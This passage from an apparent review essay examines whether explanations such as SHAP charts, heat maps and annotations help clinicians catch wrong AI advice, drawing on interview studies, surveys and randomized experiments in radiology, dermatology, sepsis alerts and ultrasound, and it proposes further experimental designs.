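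Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians start using a tool and matter less as they gain experience. This is plausible and fits what Henry and colleagues heard from users of TREWS. However, none of the Australian participants had used AI-driven decision support at work, and each gave only one interview, which lasted less than an hour. They were predicting how their trust would develop, and researchers would have to follow users over months to test their predictions.

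### Comparing the model's view with one's own

Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, spent 18 months studying a Norwegian team developing a model that predicts cerebral palsy, a lifelong movement disorder, from three-minute videos of infants. They interviewed the developers, attended their meetings and watched clinicians at work for 73 hours. Three specialists tried the system on nine infants in a screening programme. The specialists saw each prediction only after deciding on the infant's treatment, to limit its effect on care.

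The developers expected the clinicians to demand technical explanations of how the model worked, but when they asked the clinicians what they would need, the clinicians could not say. The developers then showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions. For the first infant, the model and the clinicians both rated the risk as low, and nobody asked anything. For the second, the clinicians were slightly worried, but the model put the risk at 1%. Hanne, one of the specialists, asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video.

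The developers got the idea for a solution from watching the clinicians disagree about another infant. One clinician replayed ten seconds of video, pointing at what worried her, until her two colleagues saw it too. The team then built a graph of the model's risk estimate for each five-second window, so that clinicians could replay the parts the model rated as risky. When the model gave the third infant a risk of 8%, Hanne and a colleague went straight to the last 30 seconds, where the estimate rose. They noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing by itself. "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees," Hanne said.

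Strictly speaking, she could not, because the graph showed when the model's estimate had risen but not that the fist was the reason. The model might have responded to a leg movement or a change in the lighting. Holm's objection to heat maps also applies here. A heat map shows the clinician where to look and this graph showed her when, but in both cases she supplies the reason herself. The developers seem to have understood this. One said that explanation methods had not convinced the clinicians and that "it is just the output".

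The graph was still useful. The model gave the eighth infant a risk of 76%, although the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a structured assessment of the infant's movements, on which the child did not do very well. This gave the clinicians new evidence that did not depend on the model. They still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely.

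Nobody could tell at that point which assessment was right, because specialists usually can't make a confident diagnosis until a child is between one and two years old. The case shows that a prediction can lead experts to look again, but not that doing so made their judgement more accurate. There was also only one serious disagreement among the nine infants, which leaves little to generalise from.

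This kind of comparison was probably easier because the clinicians had already reached their own conclusion, whereas a doctor responding to an alert sees the model's conclusion first. It probably also helped that they were among the few people in Norway trained to recognise early cerebral palsy. One argument for the model is that such expertise is scarce and families travel long distances to reach it. As in the cachexia study, then, the clinicians best able to check the model are those who need it least. A doctor at a small local hospital could open the same graph and replay the same five seconds without knowing what a worrying movement looks like.

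In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians thought aloud while considering AI recommendations for treating sepsis. They often weighed parts of a recommendation against their own plan instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. The way the AI presented its advice affected how useful they found it and how confident they felt. They particularly liked seeing how different treatments had turned out in similar cases. However, the AI and its explanations made the cases seem more difficult. That might be a good sign if the clinicians were noticing real complications, but not if they were spending effort on making sense of the software.

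Developers and clinicians also differ about what information matters. Mingels (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their usual work. The clinicians' request is sensible, but meeting it would not explain the model. A message such as "repeat the lactate test in two hours" may be exactly what a nurse needs, but it would not help her decide whether the alert was false.

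### Which explanations clinicians prefer

Clinicians shown several kinds of explanation usually prefer feature attributions. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, 15 German heart specialists, nurses and other staff compared a SHAP chart of feature attributions, a table of counterfactuals and an IF–THEN rule, all for the same patient. Twelve ranked the SHAP chart first, and they liked how its coloured bars let them see the main factors quickly.

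Ten of them also said that the chart agreed with their own experience. It gave the most weight to NT-proBNP, a blood marker that rises when the heart is under strain, and one cardiologist said this "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". This is somewhat reassuring, since a heart failure model that ignored NT-proBNP would be suspicious. But kidney disease can also raise NT-proBNP, so the chart might look just as convincing if the model gave a false warning about a patient with failing kidneys.

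By contrast, ten participants found the IF–THEN rule, which mentioned only two laboratory values, too simple or too obvious to be of much use. One said that he did not need the AI to restate what he already knew. Participants criticised the rule for adding nothing to their knowledge, although they gave SHAP credit for confirming it. Their ratings may reflect how detailed an explanation looked more than how much it taught them about the model.

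The interviewers also asked what participants could learn from each explanation about the prediction's reliability or accuracy. Nine commented positively on SHAP, although its chart doesn't show how often the model is right. Eleven said SHAP would help them know when to trust the model. The developers had trained that model on only 173 observations from 118 patients to produce examples for the interviews, and they considered it unfit for clinical use. The chart would have looked much the same with a good model, so the participants' favourable comments can't have depended on the quality of this one.

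Brown and colleagues measured the influence of explanations more directly. Before seeing an explanation, the nurses and physicians ranked the five measurements they thought best indicated that the patient was in danger. Afterwards they could change the ranking. Each explanation changed the position of 0.68 measurements on average, and attributions had the largest effect, at 0.81. The explanations therefore had some influence on clinicians, but most of their rankings stayed the same.

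Participants who already trusted medical AI more also found the explanations easier to understand. Each extra point of initial trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with an increase of about a third of a point in self-rated understanding. People who trust AI may know more about it, or they may simply rate anything to do with it more generously. Researchers cannot tell which is true from a questionnaire.

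*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of clinicians' preferences differing from good judgement. Ten Italian clinicians each considered ten patients who had come to hospital with Covid-19. For each patient, they saw predictions of whether the person needed admission and three explanations: a SHAP chart, a decision tree, and a Bayesian network (a diagram of how the model's variables depend on one another). They preferred SHAP overall. The two who thought aloud spent about 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and over 30 seconds on each tree.

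The researchers had chosen cases so that half the predictions were wrong, and the participants knew that some would be. They still agreed with 86% of all the predictions. Even if they agreed with all 50 correct predictions, they must have agreed with at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%). More experienced clinicians tended to agree more often, and the two who were sceptical about AI agreed 90% of the time. The three who said they were familiar with AI agreed between 70% and 80% of the time.

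Some of this agreement may have been reasonable. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had done during the pandemic, and participants' think-aloud comments suggested that many of these patients were borderline cases. The five correct predictions also always came first, which gave participants time to develop confidence in the system. Everyone saw explanations, so the study can't show that they caused the agreement. To test this, Bergomi and colleagues would have needed to record the clinicians' own decisions beforehand and include a group that saw only predictions, as in the controlled experiments on correct and incorrect AI advice.

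Preferences also vary by job. The infectious disease specialists chose SHAP as their favourite in 72% of assessments, compared with 44% for the emergency doctors. One emergency doctor liked the decision tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts he used at work. By contrast, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians from several fields and found that feature scores could be hard to believe because they were so simple. Matching an explanation to a specialty's habits may well save time, but it could also make the explanation too persuasive, because a familiar format gives a doctor less reason to stop and think.

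### What clinicians say would earn their trust

Unlike a dozen interviews, a large survey can show which concerns are widespread. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* (Ratnaparkhi, Moore and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 941 physicians at US teaching institutions during 2023. When asked what would encourage them to use AI, 81% chose proof that it worked in clinical practice and 73% chose better integration into their workflow. The most common reservation, shared by 79%, was that AI would make clinical errors.

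These answers seem to favour Durán and Jongsma, who want trust to rest on evidence of reliability. But respondents could tick any number of options, so the survey does not show what they would give up to get that evidence. A doctor might want both a good trial and an explanation of each alert. The sample may also lean towards people interested in AI, because the survey reached physicians through their training programme coordinators and nobody knows how many received it. Attitudes have probably also changed since 2023, now that far more doctors have used AI.

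Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six health professionals and gave a questionnaire to 41 for a smaller study, *Towards HCXAI*. Participants ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as influences on their trust, but they consistently asked for explanations as a tool for their own use. These answers are compatible if clinicians want evidence to decide whether to use a system at all, and explanations to help them with a particular patient. In that case, a hospital that provided explanations in place of validation would not give clinicians the evidence they want when deciding whether to use the system.

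People may misreport what influences their trust, so it helps to compare their reactions to different scenarios. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions Among Medical Students*, 68 clinicians each rated one of three descriptions of AI in use. Average ratings of explainability were 3.92 for a triage system and about 4.5 for two other systems, one of them Watson. Ratings of trustworthiness did not differ detectably between the three. This is weak evidence that trust does not simply follow explainability, because the study was too small to detect anything but large differences, and the descriptions differed in more than how explainable the systems were. Clinicians may also respond differently to a real alert than to a written description.

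Knowledge of AI also seems to affect trust, though perhaps not in a consistent direction. In an online survey of 165 health professionals and students in Spain in late 2024, those who were more familiar with AI trusted it more. In the Italian study, the three clinicians who knew something about AI agreed with it least. Three people are too few to contradict a survey, and the two results may be compatible, since someone who knows AI well might trust it more in general and still be quicker to notice when it is wrong. A survey that measures only general trust would not capture the ability to notice errors, which matters more for oversight.

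Some clinicians interviewed by Röber and colleagues were concerned about taking responsibility for decisions made with AI, even when they trusted it enough. Mingels reports that clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to institutions, but said they had limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors.

### Explanations in everyday use

Interviews about prototypes leave out the interruptions and time pressure of a real ward. Ayorinde, Mensah and colleagues (2024), in *Health Care Professionals' Experience of Using AI*, reviewed 25 studies, published up to 2023, of AI tools that clinicians were using in their work. In ten of them, clinicians or researchers raised concerns about a lack of understanding of what the output meant or how the tool had produced it.

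The score often confused users of sepsis alerts. One user asked whether a fall from 25 to 20 meant that a very sick patient was getting better. Some hospitals responded by adding the reasons for each alert. Most of the people interviewed found the reasons helpful, but a few found them to add to the confusion. At another hospital, nurses and emergency physicians said they lacked the knowledge to assess whether the model, Sepsis Watch, was valid. The hospital had made a group of nurses the model's main users, trained them extensively and had them pass the results on to physicians. This concentrates knowledge of the tool in a few people, so the physician who makes the decision depends on the nurse's reading of the alert as well as on the model.

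People can also discover a model's weaknesses without any explanation. One person involved in introducing a sepsis tool expected it to predict sepsis, but later realised that it mostly flagged patients who already met the criteria for severe sepsis. As with the Epic Sepsis Model, this was a pattern across many patients, which a list of factors for any one patient might not have revealed.

Lebovitz and colleagues studied US radiologists who used AI to help diagnose breast and lung cancer and to estimate bone age. The radiologists were often puzzled when a tool disagreed with them. One said "I have no idea what it's thinking" when a tool marked tissue that looked just like the normal tissue nearby.

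Some radiologists dealt with this through what Lebovitz and colleagues call "interrogation practices". They went back to the image and tried to relate the tool's result to their own knowledge until they could reconcile the two or decide between them. The disagreement made them more uncertain at first, but this process left them less uncertain about their final judgements. It also took time, which one radiologist thought was worthwhile with the CT tool because it helped lung nodules stand out. Another complained that the mammography tool detected tiny calcium deposits better than she did but also marked many that did not matter. Radiologists have less reason to investigate each mark if most turn out to be irrelevant.

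Elsewhere, some clinicians did not act on the AI's output. Researchers who studied BoneXpert, a program that estimates the maturity of children's bones from X-rays, found three Dutch hospitals where the doctors who had requested the scans did not trust the program and repeated every analysis by hand. Doing so protects patients from the program's errors but loses the time it was meant to save. Physicians who received alerts about patients at high risk of dying within a year often had no time to act on them because they were busy with the patients' immediate problems. An explanation of the score would not have helped the physician who asked of such a result, "What do I do with this information?"

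Clinicians who use AI at work question it in some settings and ignore it in others, and in several studies they used it mainly as a reminder or to confirm what they already thought. Using it for confirmation is the hardest habit to assess, because a doctor who looks at an alert only to confirm her own opinion will rarely follow a false alert that contradicts her, but will also gain little from a correct one.

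These accounts don't show how often clinicians open an explanation, how long they look at it or what they do next. People are poor at remembering such details, and they may read more carefully than usual when they know a researcher is watching. The software could record these details instead. Hospitals could then compare true and false alerts to see whether doctors who opened the explanation were more likely to dismiss the false ones. That comparison could still mislead, because doctors may open explanations mainly when they already have doubts.

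## Experiments on decisions with correct and incorrect AI advice

Researchers can make a fairer comparison by choosing at random which clinicians see explanations. In the most useful experiments, they also give every clinician both correct and incorrect AI advice, then test whether explanations help clinicians reject the incorrect advice without rejecting more of the correct advice.

Some experiments include only correct AI advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* did this partly to keep the study short, and acknowledges that wrong advice could have made participants perform worse. Participants in such a study can get every case right by copying the AI, so an explanation that only made them follow the AI more often would look like a success.

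### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

Suppose 100 patients each have one of two diseases, and the AI diagnoses 80 of them correctly. Without explanations, doctors follow the AI 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. They correctly diagnose the 56 patients for whom they follow correct advice and the 6 for whom they reject wrong advice, because rejecting one diagnosis means choosing the other. Their accuracy is 62%.

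Now suppose explanations make doctors follow the AI 85% of the time, again whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy rises to 71%, but they accept 17 wrong diagnoses instead of 14 and are no better at telling right advice from wrong. A different explanation could produce the same accuracy by helping them tell the two apart.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct diagnoses |
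|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 (70%) | 14 (70%) | 56 + 6 = 62 |
| Persuasive explanation | 68 (85%) | 17 (85%) | 68 + 3 = 71 |
| Informative explanation | 60 (75%) | 9 (45%) | 60 + 11 = 71 |

If $p$ is the share of cases the AI gets right, and $f_R$ and $f_W$ are the shares of right and wrong advice that doctors follow, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,f_R + (1-p)(1-f_W)$$

The difference $f_R - f_W$ measures how well doctors tell right advice from wrong. It is zero in the first two rows of the table and 30 percentage points in the third. If a study reports only overall accuracy, readers cannot tell the second row from the third, but the distinction matters when the AI is less accurate. If the AI were right about only 40 patients in 100, the persuasive explanation would lower doctors' accuracy from 46% to 43%.

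Even the doctors in the third row do worse than the AI alone, which is right 80% of the time. Because they see four times as much right advice as wrong advice, they would have to be more than four times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice to beat it. An explanation can therefore improve doctors' judgement and still leave them less accurate than if they had accepted all of the AI's advice.

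### Heat maps that highlighted the wrong part of an X-ray

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, published as *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

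The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI, then six with it. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw a heat map with each prediction.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The model's heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. This made the experiment a favourable test for explanations, because the heat maps showed evidence of the fault.

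Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed with each model.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heat maps reduced the harm from the biased models by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The true effect could range from slightly increasing the harm to removing almost two-thirds of it. The university's announcement that clinicians "aren't able to catch" bad advice is too strong. But even if heat maps reduced the harm by 7.2 points, the biased models would still have lowered clinicians' accuracy by about four points, so a hospital could not rely on heat maps for protection.

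The results don't suggest that the heat maps were especially persuasive, either. A purely persuasive explanation would have helped clinicians with the standard model and made the biased models more harmful, but the estimated effect of the heat maps was a small improvement in both cases. Perhaps many clinicians paid little attention to them.

A heat map of this kind helps only if the clinician realises that the colours show what the model used, that bones are poor evidence of pneumonia, and that the prediction therefore deserves less weight. She might instead dismiss the highlighted bones as a flaw in the heat map. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Someone who has never heard of this problem is unlikely to guess from highlighted bones that the model has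 learned to detect old age.

A smaller experiment with an ordinary model also found little benefit from saliency heat maps. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. The neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. The conditions came in a fixed order, so practice could account for some of the gains.

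### Whether experienced doctors resist wrong advice

A more recent experiment seems to show that doctors resist wrong advice well. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs each. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written rationale. The AI was right about 79% of the time. When it was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed with any of the four displays.

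But the doctors had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, because they had to name the disease from a single photograph with no information about the patient. If a doctor misdiagnosed a rash and then copied the AI's wrong answer, her accuracy would not have changed. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes doctors' expertise as a "firewall", but their accuracy could have been nearly the same even if they had accepted most of the wrong advice.

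Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were right about some of the cases that the AI got right and none of those it got wrong. They found more among 320 medical students doing the same task than among the doctors. However, each doctor saw only two or three cases that the AI got wrong. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get all of these wrong about three times in four, and so would probably count as deferential. The measure therefore partly reflects diagnostic skill. This also weakens the finding that deferential doctors were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice, since any doctor who got even one of those cases right was not counted as deferential.

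The benefit of the predictions was clearer. AI advice raised the accuracy of the doctors' first diagnosis by 21.5 percentage points. It raised the share of cases in which any of their three diagnoses was right by 43.5 points. Many doctors probably added the AI's answer to their list without putting it first. That would be a sensible way to use uncertain advice, but it would also mean they often ranked a correct answer below a wrong one of their own.

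Doctors who saw only the prediction improved most, by about 26 points, according to the trade publication HospiMedica (*New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, 2026). The group that improved least gained about 18 points, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore does not show that explanations made doctors less accurate, but it gives no sign that they helped. Heat maps made doctors slightly but significantly more confident, while predictions alone did not. This fits the warning by Babic and colleagues that explanations can create a false sense of understanding, although Xu and colleagues did not test what the doctors had understood.

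Half the participants diagnosed each photograph before seeing the AI's advice, and the other half saw the advice first. The order made no detectable difference to the accuracy of their final answers. Xu and colleagues argue that seeing the AI's advice first makes people defer to it more, but their evidence comes from the same flawed measure.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

The strongest recent case for explanations comes from a study of brain scans. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) tested 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries. Each looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 CT scans in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The annotations made participants less likely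 to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial, which Yesil (2026) summarises in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*. The AI was right about 80% of the scans. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, which would take a reader who is normally right 75% of the time to about 85%. This increase is relative to using no AI, so it includes the benefit of the prediction as well as any benefit from the annotations. It also covers only correct advice, so it doesn't show whether annotations helped readers reject wrong advice.

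Gaube and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice. This depends partly on how often the AI is right. Suppose a reader sees 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, and she rejects 20% of the correct ones and accepts half the wrong ones. She will make 8 mistakes by rejecting correct advice and 5 by accepting wrong advice, even though her error rate is much lower when the advice is correct. If she responded the same way to a sepsis alert whose flags are 88% false, accepting wrong advice would be the more common mistake.

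Annotations may help because the reader can check them without knowing anything about the model. If the AI marks a spot as blood, a radiologist can look at the spot and decide whether it is. The mark describes the scan more than it explains how the model reached its answer. When the AI misses a bleed, the radiologist has no mark to check. The software qER, which Novak et al. (2026) tested on head CT scans, overlays a marker on each abnormality it finds. When it finds none, it reports only that it has analysed the image and identified no target abnormalities.

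In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 participants were also significantly more accurate with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone. The gain was unrelated to their experience. This is good evidence that explanations can improve accuracy beyond what predictions alone achieve, but the average gain could come from following more correct advice, rejecting more wrong advice, or both.

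In an earlier trial with chest X-rays, Gaube and colleagues found that explained advice helped physicians who were not radiologists, but radiologists did not improve significantly. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that the researchers wanted more research on how to help non-experts while limiting blind over-reliance.

Two experiments come closer to showing better judgement. In the lung lesion experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite, saliency maps led to more appropriate reliance. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* found a similar pattern in participants' confidence when they identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was right, their confidence rose by an average of 0.41 points with explanations and 0.30 without. When it was wrong, their confidence fell by an average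 of 0.15 points with explanations and 0.06 without. Informative explanations should have these effects, but the estimates were so imprecise that the researchers called for a larger study.

### Explanations that make wrong advice more persuasive

Wrong AI advice can do harm even when it comes without an explanation. In a 2020 study of skin cancer diagnosis by Philipp Tschandl and colleagues, clinicians at various levels of experience made worse decisions with a wrong AI output than with no AI. In *Explaining decisions without explainability?*, McCradden and Stedman (2024) discuss this study and other early experiments, including one by Maia Jacobs and colleagues on choosing antidepressants. That experiment compared five conditions and found that wrong recommendations did the most harm when they came with explanations naming the patient features behind them.

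A wrong antidepressant recommendation may be particularly easy to justify. Suppose the AI suggests a sedating drug and lists the patient's insomnia as a reason. The insomnia is real and sedation is a sensible response to it, but the drug could still be wrong because of a heart condition that the list doesn't mention. A psychiatrist who checks the listed reasons against the record will find them all true, and can find the mistake only by considering what the list leaves out.

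Xu and colleagues measured the same effect in 623 members of the public, who judged whether moles were cancerous. Without AI, these participants were correct about 70% of the time, so their accuracy could fall further than the doctors' could. Each participant saw ten correct AI predictions and two wrong ones.

| What participants saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
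|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |

Similar images added 2.3 points to the gain from correct advice and 2.4 points to the loss from incorrect advice, much like the persuasive explanation in the worked example. Overall accuracy still rose because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If it had been wrong about half the moles and people had responded the same way, similar images would have lowered their accuracy by about 3 points. However, the differences between the displays are small, and clinicians may respond differently.

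Persuasion is also a problem for studies that count acceptance as a benefit. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for patients awaiting surgery before and after seeing AI advice. They accepted the advice more readily when it came with an explanation in clinical terms than when it came alone or with SHAP values. Doctors who accepted more advice also tended to report more trust and satisfaction.

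This result suggests that doctors find clinical reasons more convincing than SHAP values. Acceptance rates alone can't show whether that is good for patients, because the doctors may have accepted more correct advice, more wrong advice, or more of both. A developer who chose explanations by how often doctors accepted the advice could choose the most persuasive explanation instead of the most informative one.

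### Differences between individual clinicians

Clinicians also differ greatly in how they respond to wrong advice. McCradden and Stedman describe a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which some clinicians accepted every wrong recommendation about chest X-rays and others rejected every one.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues studied these differences more closely in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025). Nine sonographers and one obstetrics trainee estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so estimating age by eye was unfamiliar to them. Each participant judged 65 images in each of three stages: alone, then with the model's estimate, then with its estimate and an explanation. The stages were at least a day apart.

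The "this looks like that" explanations highlighted parts of the new image and showed similar parts of training images from fetuses of known age. Participants' estimates of fetal age were off by an average of 23.5 days without the model, 15.7 days with its estimates, and 14.3 days with both its estimates and explanations. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant. The model's own estimates were off by only 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying them.

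With explanations, six participants became more accurate and four became less accurate. The average errors of two participants each fell by 7.1 days, while those of two others rose by 4.4 and 4.6 days. The participant whose error rose by 4.4 days had agreed with the model on 97% of images when she saw only its estimates, but on 69% once she saw explanations. She wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". One of the two who improved by 7.1 days went from 49% agreement to 98%, and said that seeing which areas the model focused on had increased their trust and understanding.

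The explanations affected how much both participants trusted a model that was usually more accurate than they were. The first may have been right that the explanations were poor, since the model's example images sometimes looked little like the new image, which confused several other participants. But a model can give a poor explanation for a good estimate, so rejecting estimates because of their explanations made her less accurate.

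Some of the smaller changes are probably due to chance. If a person's errors vary from image to image with a standard deviation of 15 days, their average error over 65 images has a standard error of almost 2 days. Everyone also completed the three stages in the same order, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

Nicolson and colleagues measured how much the model influenced each estimate with a quantity called the weight of advice:

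$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{revised estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{model's estimate}}$$

Someone who first estimates 200 days, sees the model's prediction of 220, and changes her estimate to 213 has a weight of advice of 13/20, or 0.65. The average weight of advice was 0.65 with predictions alone and 0.71 with explanations, but the difference was not significant.

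They also proposed a new measure of appropriate reliance. A participant relied on the model appropriately if she moved towards its estimate when that estimate was closer to the truth than her first estimate, or did not move towards it when it was further away. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images with predictions and 69.2% with explanations, but the difference was again not significant.

This measure suits age estimation better than counting right and wrong answers, because estimates of age are rarely exactly right. But like overall accuracy, it can reward participants for simply following the model. If the model's estimate is better than the participant's on 80% of images, a participant who always moves towards it will score 80% without distinguishing good estimates from bad ones. To detect better judgement, researchers need to report separately how often participants moved towards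 the model when it was better and when it was worse.

Nicolson and colleagues found no relationship between the change in accuracy and age, experience or earlier opinions of AI, although with ten participants they could have detected only a very strong one. The participants who benefited were mostly those who later said the explanations had helped. By contrast, Myura Nagendran and colleagues, who studied prescribing in intensive care, found no correlation between how useful doctors said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them.

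These two findings are compatible, because an explanation could strongly influence a doctor and still make her less accurate. If clinicians can tell when explanations are helping them, hospitals could let each clinician turn the explanations off, but ten people are too few to base that policy on.

### Learning from what happens to patients

Clinicians might also discover a model's mistakes by seeing what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, in two experiments with 223 physicians. The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, with no explanation. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

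The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Yet the physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at an average of 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug. So the label led them to overestimate the drug for the "highly sensitive" patients, while their average rating for the others was nearly correct.

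Following the labels was part of the problem, because it produced misleading evidence. A physician who treated patients at the average rates would have seen about 19 recoveries among the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 14 among the others, only because she had given the drug to more of the first group. She would also have left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, and the physicians still did not realise this.

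The task was artificial because physicians knew only the patients' labels and could not use their medical knowledge. On a ward, they would have symptoms and test results that might contradict the AI. But they would also see patients over months, often without learning the outcome, which makes patterns harder to notice. In interviews, clinicians often say they come to trust an AI tool through experience. These experiments show that experience can strengthen trust in a tool that is wrong, because acting on its advice changes what clinicians see.

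### Why clinicians miss wrong advice

An explanation might fail to help a clinician catch an error for at least three reasons: it may contain no sign of the error, she may not have time to study it, or she may not have the skill to interpret it. The remedies differ, since a better explanation method won't help a doctor who has ten seconds per alert, and training won't help if right and wrong outputs come with equally good explanations.

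The existing experiments give only limited evidence about which reason matters most. Jabbour and colleagues used biased models whose heat maps showed a visible sign of the fault, so a lack of information probably does not explain their result. Lack of skill is more plausible, because few participants knew that such bias was possible. Jabbour herself said that the clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating". But the researchers did not report a scored test of whether clinicians could read the heat maps, so some may have understood them and trusted the model anyway.

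The sonographers spent 19.6 seconds on each image with explanations and 17.2 seconds without, a difference that could be due to chance. They could hardly have studied several pairs of images closely in the extra 2.4 seconds, unless practice had made the rest of the task quicker. None had used heat maps for image analysis before, so lack of skill may also have affected the results. The experiment cannot separate the effects of brief viewing and lack of skill, because people who do not know what to look for have little reason to keep looking.

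Researchers could separate the three causes by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change | What would happen if this were the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation contains no sign of error | Give specialists in both the disease and the method unlimited time to sort right outputs from wrong ones | Even the specialists would do no better with the explanation |
| Clinicians lack time | Give randomly chosen clinicians fewer cases per hour | They would reject more wrong advice but no more right advice |
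| Clinicians lack skill | Teach randomly chosen clinicians how to read the explanation and which faults to look for | They would reject more wrong advice but no more right advice |

The first test should come before the others, because clinicians can't learn to find a sign that isn't there. The other two would work best as a single experiment with four groups, including one that gets both training and time, because the two changes might help only in combination. Researchers could also ask clinicians what the model had relied on in each case. A clinician who answers "the bones" and still accepts the diagnosis of pneumonia has read the heat map correctly but has not drawn the right conclusion from it.

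Another approach scrambles the explanation and leaves the advice unchanged. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose an insulin dose alone, then with the AI's suggested dose, and then with the same dose and a faulty explanation. The researchers made the faulty explanations by randomly reassigning contributions among the patient's features, and did not tell the clinicians they were faulty. Experts checked that none of the new combinations were medically plausible.

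If clinicians respond to a scrambled explanation the same way as a real one, they are not using what it says, and its presence may be reassuring them. If they become less confident, they are at least reading it. Comparing scrambled and real explanations isolates the effect of the content, but the insulin study did this in only ten cases. The comparison also tests whether clinicians notice a nonsensical explanation, which is easier than noticing wrong advice behind a sensible one.

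Any of these experiments would need many more wrong predictions than most studies include. In the study by Xu and colleagues, each doctor saw two or three wrong predictions, which gave about 96 decisions with wrong advice for each type of display. If doctors followed 50% of wrong advice with one display and 40% with another, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 14 points either way, even if every decision were independent. An explanation that prevented a fifth of these mistakes could therefore appear to have no effect.

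With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a doctor would have to assess 200 patients to see ten wrong predictions. Showing each doctor more wrong predictions would make the estimates more precise, but could also change how doctors behave. If half of the advice is wrong, they may soon become more suspicious than they would be of a tool that is usually right. Recruiting more doctors and keeping errors as rare as they are in practice would be better, but it costs much more.

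## Written reasoning from language models

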